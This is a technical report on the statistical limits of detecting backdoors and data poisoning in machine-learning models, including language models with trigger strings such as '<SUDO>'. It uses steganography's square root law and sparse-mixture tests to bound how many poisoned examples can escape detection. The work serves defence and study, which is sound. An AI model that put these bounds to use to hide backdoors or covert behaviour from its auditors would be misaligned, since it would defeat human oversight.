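# Information-theoretic limits on detecting hidden conditional behaviours in AI models

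## Hidden conditional behaviour and what it means to detect it

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model give an unwanted response when the input meets a certain condition, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. An attacker can install a backdoor by inserting or altering training examples, which are then called poisoned examples. An attacker who controls the training can also tamper with the training process or with the weights, the numbers that training produces.

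Much of the early work concerned image classifiers. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, describe a 2017 demonstration in which a traffic-sign detector classified stop signs with a sticker on them as speed limit signs. Since then, attackers and defenders have kept beating each other's latest methods, which is one reason theorists look for limits that hold for every possible detector.

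Language models can carry very simple backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to write gibberish after the string `<SUDO>` and to write normally otherwise. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried. In samples published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, the largest model fluently continued the opening of a research paper with a passage about lowering drug doses for patients with organ damage. When the trigger was added to the same opening, the model produced random words and symbols from several languages.

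The researchers ran 300 text excerpts through each model with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. In a second experiment, the trigger switched the model from English to German, so they could count individual successes. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden response, was close to 100%. When they tried strings that resembled the trigger, the model almost always stayed in English, so a tester who guessed nearly the right string would usually see nothing odd.

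The gibberish backdoor comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which reported that without the trigger, poisoned models "behave indistinguishably from unpoisoned ones". The paper based this on how often the models wrote gibberish. Two models can write gibberish equally often and still differ in many ways that nobody measured. Anyone who calls a backdoor undetectable has to specify which tests the examiner may run, and on what.

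### What a detector looks for, and what it can look at

"Backdoor detection" covers at least three tasks: deciding whether a backdoor is present, identifying the training examples or live inputs that carry it, and recovering the trigger rule. Someone who has recovered the rule can usually do the other two with little extra work, but doing those two does not necessarily reveal the rule. For example, an auditor might notice that a collection of documents contains too much gibberish to be an accident and still not know which string triggers the backdoor.

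The jobs can also differ in difficulty. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, constructed backdoors that no efficient examiner can find from the model alone, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore also gave the defender a particular input that may or may not set off the backdoor. In their game, the attacker chooses an ordinary function, and then a trigger is drawn at random. The attacker supplies a modified function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the modified function with its trigger, with equal probability, and must tell which. An efficient defender can win this game for some classes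 of function. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it freely could hide it too easily.

A detector may have access to the training data, the weights (white-box access), or only the model's answers to queries (black-box access). Someone who downloads a model gets the weights and can also query it, while a customer of an online service usually gets only the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the weakness of spot checks with a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside provider. The bank tests the classifier on a held-out sample of applications and finds it accurate, but learns nothing about kinds of applications too rare to appear in the sample.

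Pichler and colleagues rank a detector with the training data above one with only the finished weights, since whoever has the data can train the model and get weights too. This ranking makes sense for backdoors that arrive through the data, but it fails for one that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, in which the trainer uses exactly the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm draws. The training data contain no trace of this backdoor, so an auditor could read every example without finding it.

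### Detection as a choice between two distributions

Proving that no detector works requires a definition of "detector" broad enough to cover all of them. Statisticians get one by supposing that the examiner's evidence comes from either the clean distribution, P₀, if there is no backdoor, or a second probability distribution, P₁, if there is one. The evidence can be a training set, a set of weights or a record of queries and answers.

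Pichler and colleagues suppose that each of N training examples comes from the attacker's distribution with probability γ and from the clean distribution otherwise. When exactly m of the N examples are poisoned, the poisoning rate γ is m/N. Weights also have a distribution, because training uses random numbers, so two honest runs on the same data normally end with different weights. The comparison is therefore between two ways of producing models, and a finished model is one draw from one of them.

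A test is any rule that looks at the evidence and either raises an alarm or stays silent. It gives a false alarm when it goes off on honest evidence, and a miss when it stays silent on backdoored evidence. Let R be the set of outcomes on which it raises the alarm. The false-alarm rate is P₀(R), the miss rate is 1 − P₁(R), and the two add up to

1 − [P₁(R) − P₀(R)].

The best test makes the bracket as large as possible. To do that, R should contain every outcome that is at least as likely under P₁ as under P₀, and no others. This is the likelihood-ratio test, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma is the theorem that no other test achieves a lower total. The largest value the bracket can take is the total variation distance (TV), the biggest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Hence

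lowest possible (false-alarm rate + miss rate) = 1 − TV(P₀, P₁).

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) gives the full proof. When the total variation distance (TV) is 0, the two distributions are identical and the evidence cannot distinguish them, and when it is 1, some test never errs. If honest and backdoored evidence are equally likely beforehand, the best test is wrong with probability ½ − ½TV, the form Pichler and colleagues use. That test requires knowing both distributions. A real defender rarely knows the attacker's distribution, so detectors in practice can have a much higher error rate than the formula gives.

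### A biased coin

Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads 55% of the time. After a single toss of one of them, the best test is to call the coin biased if it lands heads. This gives a false alarm 50% of the time when the coin is fair and a miss 45% of the time when it is biased. The two error rates sum to 0.95, and the total variation distance (TV) between the coins is 0.05. (These figures are this report's own calculations and assume independent tosses.)

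After 100 tosses, the best test is to call the coin biased if there are 53 or more heads. The false-alarm and miss rates are then both about 31%, so their sum is about 0.62 and the TV is about 0.38. With 1,000 tosses, the false-alarm rate drops to roughly 5% and the miss rate to roughly 6%, because evidence accumulates across tosses even though the bias in each toss is the same.

TV fixes only the sum of the errors, a limitation that *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) sets out to overcome. In practice, a defender who screens many honest models cannot tolerate false alarms on 31% of them. Moving the threshold from 53 heads to 62 cuts false alarms to about 1%, but the test then misses the biased coin about 90% of the time. TV alone implies only that it misses at least 60%. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all published defences come with results on backdoored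 models but no false-alarm rate on clean ones, so the sum of the errors cannot be calculated.

For large collections of data TV is awkward to compute, and theorists usually go through one of two other measures. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under P₁, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

KL(P₁, P₀) = Σ P₁(x) log[P₁(x)/P₀(x)].

The chi-square divergence (χ²) gives more weight to outcomes that P₁ makes much more common than P₀ does:

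χ²(P₁, P₀) = Σ P₁(x)²/P₀(x) − 1.

KL adds over independent observations, so 100 tosses have 100 times the KL of one. For χ², the quantity 1 + χ² multiplies. KL is never larger than χ², and both give upper bounds on TV. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses Pinsker's inequality in the form TV ≤ √(KL/2). The coin's KL is about 0.005 per toss and 0.5 per 100 tosses, so TV over 100 tosses is at most 0.50, and its true value is 0.38. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) gives the corresponding bound for χ², TV² ≤ χ²/4, which is exact for a single toss of this coin.

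A small KL or χ² therefore guarantees that detection is hard, but a large one does not show that it is easy. If a trigger string never occurs in clean data, P₀ gives it probability zero, so the ratio in both formulas becomes infinite, and so do KL and χ². Yet if one training example in a thousand is poisoned, the TV for one randomly chosen example is at most 0.001, and an examiner who looks at one example will almost certainly not see the string. KL and χ² are infinite because a single sighting of the string would prove that the data are poisoned to anyone who knows that clean data never contain it.

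### Tests that exist but cost too much

The formula 1 − TV assumes no limit on the examiner's computing time. A backdoor is statistically undetectable when the honest and backdoored distributions are so close in TV that no test, however long it runs, does much better than guessing. It is computationally undetectable when no test that runs in feasible time does much better than guessing, though a slower one might. Feasible time here means polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

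Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as undetectable if every feasible test flags honest and backdoored models almost equally often. The difference between the two rates must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter (a size setting comparable to key length) grows. They define this separately for examiners with white-box access, with black-box access, and with access only to averages such as the overall error rate.

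A model with a password shows how a hidden behaviour can be detectable in principle but take too long to find in practice. Suppose the model answers normally unless the input contains a secret 128-bit number chosen at random. Its answers differ from a clean model's on inputs containing that number, so an examiner with unlimited queries would be certain to find it by trying every number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, and at a billion tries a second the search would take around 10²² years (own calculation). An examiner with the weights might do better, depending on how well the attacker concealed the number in them.

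Statistical undetectability is a stronger claim, and a secret key does not rule it out. Bogdanov and colleagues construct networks with a hidden vector, which its owner can use to change any input into a distant one with nearly the same output. An exhaustive search would find such a vector, but honestly trained networks of the same design contain them too, so finding one is not evidence of tampering. Recovering the key normally means detecting the backdoor, but here it does not. The TV between the honest and backdoored models is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so a feasible test can still do very slightly better than guessing.

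The coin example also shows how the amount that can be hidden depends on the size of the hiding place. Five extra heads on average in 100 tosses give the best test the 31% error rates above. In 10,000 tosses, about 50 extra heads give nearly the same error rates, so a run 100 times as long can hide only ten times as many extra heads. Researchers in steganography, the craft of hiding messages in innocent-looking objects, call this pattern the square root law. For backdoors, the hiding place may be a training set, a set of weights or a stream of queries. The question in each case is how the chance of detection depends on the amount hidden and the size of the hiding place, and how that relationship changes with the examiner's access and computing budget.

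## How much can be hidden in a message: results from steganography

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and stops any that looks like a cipher, so they have to hide the plan inside letters that look ordinary. The warden succeeds if he notices that a letter contains a hidden message, even if he cannot read it.

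Researchers now apply the same scenario to digital files. The innocent file is called the cover and the hidden message is called the payload. The sender embeds the payload in the cover, and the receiver extracts it with a secret key that the two agreed on beforehand. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) describes a General Electric employee who emailed himself a picture of a sunset in 2018 with 40 Excel and MATLAB files hidden in it. The company's intrusion detection system did not flag the picture.

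One of the simplest embedding methods works on uncompressed greyscale images, in which each pixel is a number from 0 to 255. The sender goes through the pixels in an order set by the key and replaces the last binary digit of each with one bit of the payload. This changes a pixel's brightness by at most one step, which is too little to see. A computer can detect the change easily, though, because the method turns some 100s into 101s and some 101s into 100s. With a large payload, this makes the two values about equally common, unlike in most photographs.

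Theorists usually assume that the warden knows the embedding method and lacks only the key. Many also assume that he knows the exact probability distribution of honest covers, an assumption that favours him.

### Cachin's criterion

The warden has the same problem as the examiner in the previous section, with P₀ now the distribution of covers and P₁ the distribution of objects with a payload inside. The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed calling a system ε-secure if

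KL(P₀, P₁) = Σ P₀(x) log[P₀(x)/P₁(x)] ≤ ε,

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero, so that the two distributions are identical. The average here runs over honest covers, whereas the earlier formula for KL averaged over P₁. For the small changes that matter in this section, the two versions give nearly the same number.

Cachin's criterion limits every possible warden because processing evidence cannot increase the divergence. A warden who reduces a whole file to a verdict of "alarm" or "silence" is processing it, so the divergence between his verdicts on honest and altered files is also at most ε. If α is his false-alarm rate and β his miss rate, then

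α log[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/β] ≤ ε.

If the warden never raises a false alarm, α is 0 and the formula reduces to log(1/β) ≤ ε. His miss rate is then at least e^(−ε), or 98% when ε is 0.02. A warden who accepts some false alarms does little better, because by Pinsker's inequality his two error rates add up to at least 1 − √(ε/2), or 0.9 for the same ε (own calculations, with natural logarithms). *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) uses Pinsker's inequality as a design rule. The sender chooses the largest total variation distance she can tolerate and keeps the divergence below twice the square of that distance.

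### Deriving the square root law

How large a payload keeps the divergence below a fixed ε? Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, works through a case simple enough to do by hand. The cover is a string of n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability a. The sender replaces k of them, at places that the key selects, with message bits that are 1 with some other probability b. A warden without the key does not know which bits she replaced, so to him every bit in the altered string is 1 with probability

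a + (k/n)(b − a).

To get the divergence for one bit, Filler expands the logarithm as a power series in k/n. The terms proportional to k/n cancel, because ones become more likely by exactly as much as zeros become less likely. The largest surviving term contains the square of k/n. KL adds over independent bits, so multiplying by n gives the divergence for the whole string:

KL ≈ n · (k/n)² · (a − b)²/[2a(1 − a)] = C · k²/n,

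where C depends only on a and b. If the sender replaces a fixed share of the bits, k²/n grows in proportion to n and she is eventually caught. To keep the divergence constant she has to let k grow only as fast as √n. This is the square root law.

The biased coin from the previous section fits this formula. Suppose the cover is 100 fair bits and the sender replaces 20 of them with message bits that are 1 three times out of four. Each bit is then 1 with probability 0.55, so the divergence (0.5) and the best test's error rates (about 31% each) are the same as for 100 tosses of the coin. The 20 bits can carry a message of about 16 bits, rather than 20, because the message bits are 1 more often than 0.

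With a cover of 400 bits, she can replace 40 and send about 32 bits. The probability of a 1 drops to 0.525, the divergence is again 0.5 and the warden's error rates hardly change. A cover four times as long therefore lets her send a message twice as long. If she had replaced 20% of the longer string, the divergence would have been 2 and the warden's error rates would have fallen to about 16% each (own calculations).

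The reason is the same as for the coin. The number of ones in an honest string of n bits varies by about √n from one string to the next, so the sender can hide a shift of about that size. The security researcher Ross Anderson suspected a similar limit in 1996. He argued from the central limit theorem that a warden with more text can estimate its statistics better, so the safe rate of tampering must fall and might tend to zero.

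So far this shows only that a sender who stays below √n is safe. For a sender who exceeds it, Filler supplies a detector that simply counts the ones and raises the alarm if the count is past the halfway point between what he expects from an honest string and from an altered one. Its false-alarm rate is at most

[4a(1 − a)/(a − b)²] · n/k²,

and a similar bound applies to its misses. Both go to zero whenever k grows faster than √n. In the example, a sender who always replaces 20% of the bits gives the counting detector a false-alarm rate of at most 4% at 10,000 bits and 0.04% at a million (own calculation). The true rates are much lower, since the inequality behind the bound is crude.

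This detector requires only the frequency of ones in honest covers and in hidden messages. Filler remarks that the law applies to the sender as soon as the warden has any detector that works at all, so the assumption that the warden knows the covers perfectly is less important than it seems.

Filler excludes covers in which a is exactly 0 or 1 because the square root law does not apply to them. With such a cover, the sender can be detected from a single symbol that honest strings never contain.

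### Neighbouring pixels, hidden locations and the length of the key

Bits in real files depend on one another. In a photograph, for example, a pixel tends to resemble its neighbours. Filler therefore also proves the law for covers that form a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends on the one before it. The detector counts how often a chosen pair of values appears side by side, using a pair whose probability changes when the sender embeds something. A symbol's influence on later ones decays exponentially with distance, so the count still varies by about √n, as it would with independent symbols.

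The theorem requires that every symbol can follow every other, and that the sender changes each position independently and with the same probabilities. Current adaptive methods vary these probabilities, making most of their changes in areas like grass or gravel and few in clear sky. Vlasov reports a further proof for Markov random fields, which allow dependence in more than one direction, as in an image. El-Arsh and colleagues start from a similar model and calculate the largest payload that satisfies the divergence limit, without assuming a square root in advance. Their result agrees with the law but is far below the payloads that practical methods use. They attribute this gap to having assumed the best possible detector, which may not yet have been built for those methods.

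A sender can get more than √n bits out of √n changes, because her choice of which places to change also carries information. For example, changing at most one bit in a group of seven gives eight possibilities, enough for a three-bit message. With 100 changes among 10,000 bits, the choice of places alone can carry about 800 bits. With 1,000 changes among a million, it can carry about 11,400, so a cover 100 times as large holds about 14 times the message, rather than the ten times that √n would give (own calculations). In general the limit grows as √n log n, so the share of the cover that can carry the message still shrinks toward zero as n grows.

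The key's length matters too, as Ker (2010) points out in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*. If the sender may freely choose where to hide the payload, telling the receiver those places takes more bits than the payload itself contains. Ker proved that the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload; otherwise, an accurate detector exists even for payloads that the law would permit. A short key allows comparatively few sets of places, and a warden with unlimited computing time can check each of them.

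### Covert radio

The same square root appears when a message is hidden in noise. Suppose a sender transmits a radio signal so faint that a listener cannot tell whether anyone is transmitting. The listener adds up the power he receives over n symbols. The noise in that total varies by about √n, while a signal of power P adds nP, so P must shrink like 1/√n to stay hidden. At low power, the number of bits per symbol is roughly proportional to the power, so n symbols carry about √n bits in all. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) cites proofs that a sender and receiver who share a long enough secret can achieve this rate but cannot exceed it.

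Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, showed that the sender and receiver don't need a shared secret if the warden's channel is noisier than the receiver's. In their model, an idle sender transmits only zeros, and noise flips some of them to ones. To send a message, the sender can scatter about √n ones among n bits. The receiver can decode them, but the warden cannot distinguish them from noise, even though he knows the codebook. If the sender made any constant fraction of the bits ones, however small, the warden would notice more flips than he expects from noise alone.

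The warden can make that comparison only if he knows how many flips to expect. Che and colleagues also considered a warden who knows only that the error rate on his line lies within some range. A transmission that raises the number of flips by a constant proportion can then pass for a slightly noisier line, so the hidden message can grow in proportion to n. But if the warden can listen when nobody is transmitting, he can measure the noise, and Sobers and colleagues report that the hidden message can then grow only with the square root of n.

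Their own contribution was to add a jammer, who broadcasts noise and randomly changes its strength in each time slot. The warden may know that the jammer is there and how it chooses its power, and may use any test. Listening in other slots no longer helps him, because the noise in the slot he cares about will be different, and the sender can again transmit an amount of information proportional to n. Detection therefore depends heavily on the warden knowing what the channel is normally like, and on those conditions being stable enough for him to learn.

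### Hiding in proportion to the size of the cover

A sender can also avoid the square root law by matching the cover's distribution exactly. The divergence in Filler's formula contains the factor (a − b)², which is zero if the message bits have the same distribution as the bits they replace. For example, if the cover is a string of fair coin tosses, the sender can replace the whole string with a message encrypted under a random key of the same length. The encrypted bits are also distributed as fair coin tosses, so the warden cannot distinguish them from the cover.

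This works for other covers if the sender knows their distribution exactly. Suppose a cover is a sequence of independent letters, each with a 1/2 chance of being A, 1/4 of being B and 1/4 of being C. The sender encrypts her message and reads it from left to right, writing A for 0, B for 10 and C for 11. The letters have exactly the right frequencies, and the receiver can recover the bits from them. A thousand letters carry about 1,500 bits, and two thousand carry about 3,000 (own example). The average, 1.5 bits per letter, is the entropy of the source, which Filler gives as the maximum for any perfectly secure system.

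Few real distributions divide so neatly into halves and quarters. Minimum-entropy coupling is a more general way to pair messages with covers. It preserves both distributions and leaves as little doubt as possible about the message once the cover is seen. Ker refers to 2008 work by Ying Wang and Pierre Moulin for the theory of how much a perfectly secure system can carry, and asks whether it is realistic to know the exact distribution of the covers.

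In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn described a different approach, which requires a supply of covers but no formula for their distribution. The sender draws honest covers until one matches the next piece of her message under a rule shared with the receiver. Sending one bit per cover takes two draws on average. Sending 20 bits in a single cover would take about a million (own calculation), which is why Ker says that the payload would have to be very small. The payload still grows in proportion to the number of covers sent. Hopper and colleagues show that such systems can be computationally undetectable if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

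Capacity also grows in proportion to n if the warden is committed to a poor test. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) treats the amount a sender can hide as depending on both the channel and the detector. One example is a detector that flags any string of bits in which more than half are ones. At least half of all strings pass, so a sender who uses only those can send n − 1 bits in n positions without being flagged (own calculation). The paper also describes the usual practice of checking emailed images one at a time, without looking for a pattern across the series. A sender who can get a small amount of hidden data past such a check once can do so in every email.

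There are proofs that capacity grows like √n and others that it grows like n, and they do not contradict each other. Che and colleagues say the disagreement is over what counts as a realistic steganographic method. They advise taking the square root law "with a pinch of salt" because it does not cover every model of interest.

The case for the square root law depends on the inaccuracy of models of real covers. Ker distinguishes artificial covers, which are mathematical objects, from empirical ones such as photographs, for which every statistical model is inaccurate. A sender who matched all the statistics of neighbouring pixels would probably still disturb some relationship among larger groups, and the warden needs only one such relationship to detect the hidden message. The 2009 article *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* concludes that perfectly secure systems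 for complex covers such as digital media will probably never exist.

This argument is persuasive for photographs, but it gives no reason to expect a square-root law when a computer program produces the cover. If the program draws its output from probabilities it has calculated, whoever runs it can know them exactly, as the sender in the three-letter example did. Which law applies therefore depends on how the covers are produced and who can copy the process.

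### What happens with real images

Experiments with photographs mostly support the square root law. These experiments hide payloads in images of several sizes, train a detector at each size, and measure how fast the payload can grow with image size while the detector's accuracy stays constant. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three embedding methods against four detectors and found close agreement with the law. Filler reprints a result for compressed images in which the largest payload grew as a power of the cover size. An exact square root law would give an exponent of 0.5, and the measured exponents were 0.532 with the detector's error rate held at 10% and 0.535 with it held at 25%.

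Vlasov repeated the work with newer methods as a student project at Oxford, using 9,539 photographs from a single camera and 10,000 from several, each set cropped to between eight and ten sizes. Detection became harder as the images grew if the payload stayed the same, but easier if the payload grew in proportion to the number of pixels, n. Payloads proportional to √n kept detection accuracy roughly constant. Payloads proportional to √n log n kept it slightly closer to constant, as expected for an embedding method that chooses carefully where to hide data. Vlasov acknowledges that cropping towards the centre can change an image's character as well as its size, which is a weakness in the design because some kinds of image are easier to hide things in.

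To avoid this problem, Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023), in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, cropped each image to the region whose mix of easy and hard hiding places best matched the original's. They then used the law, including the log factor, to set payloads of 0.4 bits per pixel in images 256 pixels wide and 0.225 in images 512 pixels wide. A neural network trained to detect the payloads was right 69% of the time on the small images and 62% on the larger ones. The larger images could evidently have held more at the same detection rate, and Planolles and colleagues judged the law "not usable as it is".

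They then found, by trial and error, the payload at each size that a second network detected with 76% to 77% accuracy.

| Image width (pixels) | Bits per pixel | Total payload (bits) | Growth from the size above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.4 | about 26,000 | |
| 512 | 0.3204 | about 84,000 | 3.2 times |
| 1,024 | 0.28895 | about 303,000 | 3.6 times |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations. Each step quadruples the number of pixels, so the payload would double under a plain square-root law, grow by a factor of about 2.2 with the log factor included, and quadruple if it were proportional to the number of pixels. The measured growth is closer to a factor of four than to 2.2.

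Planolles and colleagues suggest that their images did not meet the law's assumptions of independence and very large size. The detectors may also be part of the explanation, because the law describes the best possible test, and a sender can hide more from a neural network that makes poor use of the extra pixels in a large image. Their networks did handle changes of size badly. One trained on images 1,024 pixels wide dropped from about 70% accuracy to 61% on the smallest images. That is a different task from working at a single size, so it does not establish that the detectors were partly responsible. But the experiment is a good reason not to use the square root law to predict what a particular detector will catch.

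### From messages to backdoors

Applying these results to backdoors requires choosing what corresponds to the cover, the key and the other elements of a steganographic system. The table lists the usual choices, which are analogies, and some fit better than others. The same divergence calculation applies to poisoned training data, with m poisoned examples among N in place of k changed symbols among n.

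| Steganography | Backdoors |
|---|---|
| Cover | Clean training data, or honestly trained weights |
| Embedding | Poisoning the data, or tampering with the training or the weights |
| Hidden message (payload) | The hidden behaviour |
| Key | The trigger |
| Receiver | The training algorithm, which learns the behaviour from the data, or the deployed model, which produces it when the trigger appears |
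| Warden | The detector, with access to the data, the weights or the model's answers |

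## How many poisoned examples a training set can contain before a test notices

### The mixture calculation

In the model that Pichler and colleagues use, each example in a poisoned training set comes independently from a mixture of the clean distribution, P₀, and the attacker's distribution, Pb:

P₁ = (1 − γ)P₀ + γPb.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses the same mixture. The number of poisoned examples varies a little between training sets, and its average is m = γN.

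Subtracting P₀ from both sides gives P₁ − P₀ = γ(Pb − P₀). The chi-square divergence is the sum of such differences, squared and divided by P₀, so the factor γ comes out squared:

χ²(P₁, P₀) = Σ [P₁(x) − P₀(x)]²/P₀(x) = γ²χ²(Pb, P₀).

From here on, χ² means χ²(Pb, P₀), the divergence of a single poisoned example from the clean distribution, and χ is its square root. Over N independent examples the quantity 1 + γ²χ² multiplies. Combining this with the inequality TV² ≤ χ²/4 gives

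TV ≤ ½√[(1 + γ²χ²)^N − 1].

When the right-hand side is small, it is close to mχ/(2√N), so no test can do much better than guessing while m is well below √N/χ. This is the square root law again (own derivation from standard inequalities).

For example, suppose that half of all clean documents are longer than 500 words, and that the attacker's documents are distributed like the long clean ones. Then χ² is 1. In a training set of a million documents, 100 poisoned ones give a TV of at most about 0.05, so the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least about 0.95. With 1,000 poisoned documents, the bound on TV rises to about 0.66, so the two rates could add up to as little as 0.34 (own calculations).

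The true values are easy to calculate in this case because the best test counts long documents. A clean training set contains about 500,000 long documents, give or take 500. Replacing 100 random documents with long ones adds only about 50, since about half of those replaced were already long. Replacing 1,000 adds about 500, and both error rates of the best test are then about 31%, the same as for 100 tosses of the biased coin. Replacing 5,000 brings both error rates below 1% (own calculations).

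With 100 million documents, the threshold √N/χ rises from 1,000 to 10,000 documents but falls from 0.1% to 0.01% of the data. The example only shows how the threshold scales, since extra long documents would not teach a model anything harmful. It does not show whether an attack can work with so few examples, though Souly and colleagues needed only 250.

### Poison that clean data never contain

The threshold drops quickly as the poison becomes more unusual. If only 1% of clean documents have the feature that all the poisoned ones share, χ² is 99 and the threshold in a million documents drops from 1,000 to about 100. If every poisoned document is a copy of one text that appears once in a billion clean documents, χ² is about a billion and √N/χ is 0.03, so the bound does not rule out detecting a single copy (own calculations).

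If clean data never contain the text at all, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless. Pichler and colleagues prove a cruder one that still works:

TV over N examples ≤ m · TV(P₀, Pb).

The bound reaches 1 once the attacker adds about one example that could never occur in clean data, and for such poison that is roughly right. The exact value is 1 − (1 − γ)^N, or about 0.63 when m, the expected number of poisoned examples, is 1. It falls short of 1 only because the number of poisoned examples is random, and about 37% of the training sets contain none (own calculation). In the rest, a detector that knows the clean distribution needs to see only one poisoned example.

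Nobody knows the distribution of real documents precisely. Almost every long document contains a sentence that appears nowhere else, so a detector that flagged anything new would flag nearly all of them. Defenders instead look for examples that are unusual in some measurable way, which works if the attacker has made no effort to blend in. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) studied attacks that choose poisoned examples to do as much damage as possible to a simple classifier. These examples were so unlike genuine ones that an outlier filter prevented most of the damage. Flipping the labels of genuine examples did less damage to an unprotected classifier but was much harder to detect.

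Some recent poisoned examples get through better filters. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the average attack success rate was 0.56 without a defence and between 0.48 and 0.53 after the training data was filtered with word frequencies or a language model judge.

### Knowing that some examples are poisoned

The bound on TV applies to examiners who know both P₀ and Pb. Statisticians have also worked out what an examiner can detect when they know what clean data look like but not how many examples are poisoned or how much those examples differ from clean ones. They call this problem sparse-mixture detection.

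Suppose a program scores how suspicious each training example is. The scores of clean examples follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of poisoned examples follow the same curve shifted upwards by μ. Poisoned examples are easy to pick out if μ is 10, but hard if μ is 2, because about 23,000 of a million clean examples also score above 2 (own calculation).

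The theory lets both the number of poisoned examples and the shift depend on N:

m = N^(1−β) and μ = √(2r ln N).

The exponent β measures how rare the poisoned examples are. There are √N of them at β = ½ and one at β = 1. The number r measures how much they stand out. At r = 1, the shift in their scores is about as large as the highest score among N clean examples, which is around 5.3 when N is one million.

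In 1997 the statistician Yuri Ingster found the exact boundary between the possible and the impossible, as *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (2013) recounts. When r is above the boundary, the error rates of the best test tend to zero as N grows. When r is below it, their sum tends to one, which is no better than guessing. The boundary is

r = β − ½ for β between ½ and ¾,
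r = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between ¾ and 1.

The first line follows from the mixture calculation. For a normal curve shifted by μ, χ² is e^(μ²) − 1, which is about N^(2r). Then Nγ²χ² is about N^(1−2β+2r), which shrinks to zero exactly when r is below β − ½ (own calculation). For rarer poison, most of the value of χ² comes from extremely high scores. These would be strong evidence if they occurred, but a training set with so few poisoned examples will probably contain none, so the poison has to stand out more than χ² suggests before anyone can detect it.

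The likelihood-ratio test reaches this boundary, but the examiner has to know r and β to use it. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, found a test that reaches the boundary without requiring either value. They list detecting covert radio signals among its possible uses.

The idea comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is delighted that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level. An older colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the surplus in standard deviations,

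√N × (share significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)),

and treating a value of 2 or more as a sign that something is there. The psychologist's value is −0.43.

Donoho and Jin's higher criticism statistic tests whether a set of p-values contains too many small ones. At every level α up to some limit, it measures how many standard deviations the fraction of p-values below α lies above the fraction expected by chance, and it takes the largest value. To apply it to poison, an auditor would first turn each example's score into a p-value, the probability that a clean example scores at least that high.

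One simulation applied the test to a million scores, 1,000 of which were shifted by about 2.04. If all the scores were clean, about 337 would be expected to exceed 3.4. The shifted scores add about 87 to that count, which has a standard deviation of only about 18 when all the scores are clean, so the surplus is nearly five standard deviations. At Tukey's 5% level, the surplus is under three standard deviations (own calculations). Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, repeated the simulation with a shift of 2 and found that 100 runs with shifted scores were well separated from 100 without.

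The most useful scores for detection are higher than those of a typical poisoned example. Poisoned examples are most common around 2.04, but there are far too many clean examples there for them to stand out. At higher scores both kinds become rarer, but the number of clean examples falls faster. In very large samples with a weak shift (r below ¼), the most useful score is twice the shift.

Very small p-values make the statistic erratic, so Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring any below 1/N. In their simulations with 125,000 scores, this lowered the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate from about 4.75 to 3.3.

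An auditor might prefer the simpler method of inspecting only the highest score. In the limit of large N, this works as well as the best test if at most N^(1/4) examples are poisoned, or about 32 in a million. As the number of poisoned examples approaches √N, or 1,000 in a million, the simpler method needs their scores to be shifted by at least about 1.5, whereas the shift that the best test needs drops towards zero.

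All these boundaries hold as N goes to infinity, and N may have to be enormous before they are accurate. Donoho and Jin calculated one case with √N shifted scores and r = 0.05, which is on the detectable side of the boundary. Even with ten billion scores, the expected surplus was 2.29 standard deviations, below the theoretical alarm threshold of 2.50.

The choice of score matters more than the assumption of a normal curve. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived the boundary for a much wider class of distributions and showed that higher criticism reaches it there too, under mild conditions. But reducing a document to one number can only lose information, so poison that is undetectable with one score may be obvious with a better one.

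### Saying which examples they are

Removing poison from a training set is harder than detecting that the set contains any. In the simulation above, about 424 examples score over 3.4, and roughly four in five of them are clean. Deleting all of these examples would remove only 9% of the poison. Deleting every example that scores above zero would remove about 98% of the poison, but also half of the clean data (own calculations).

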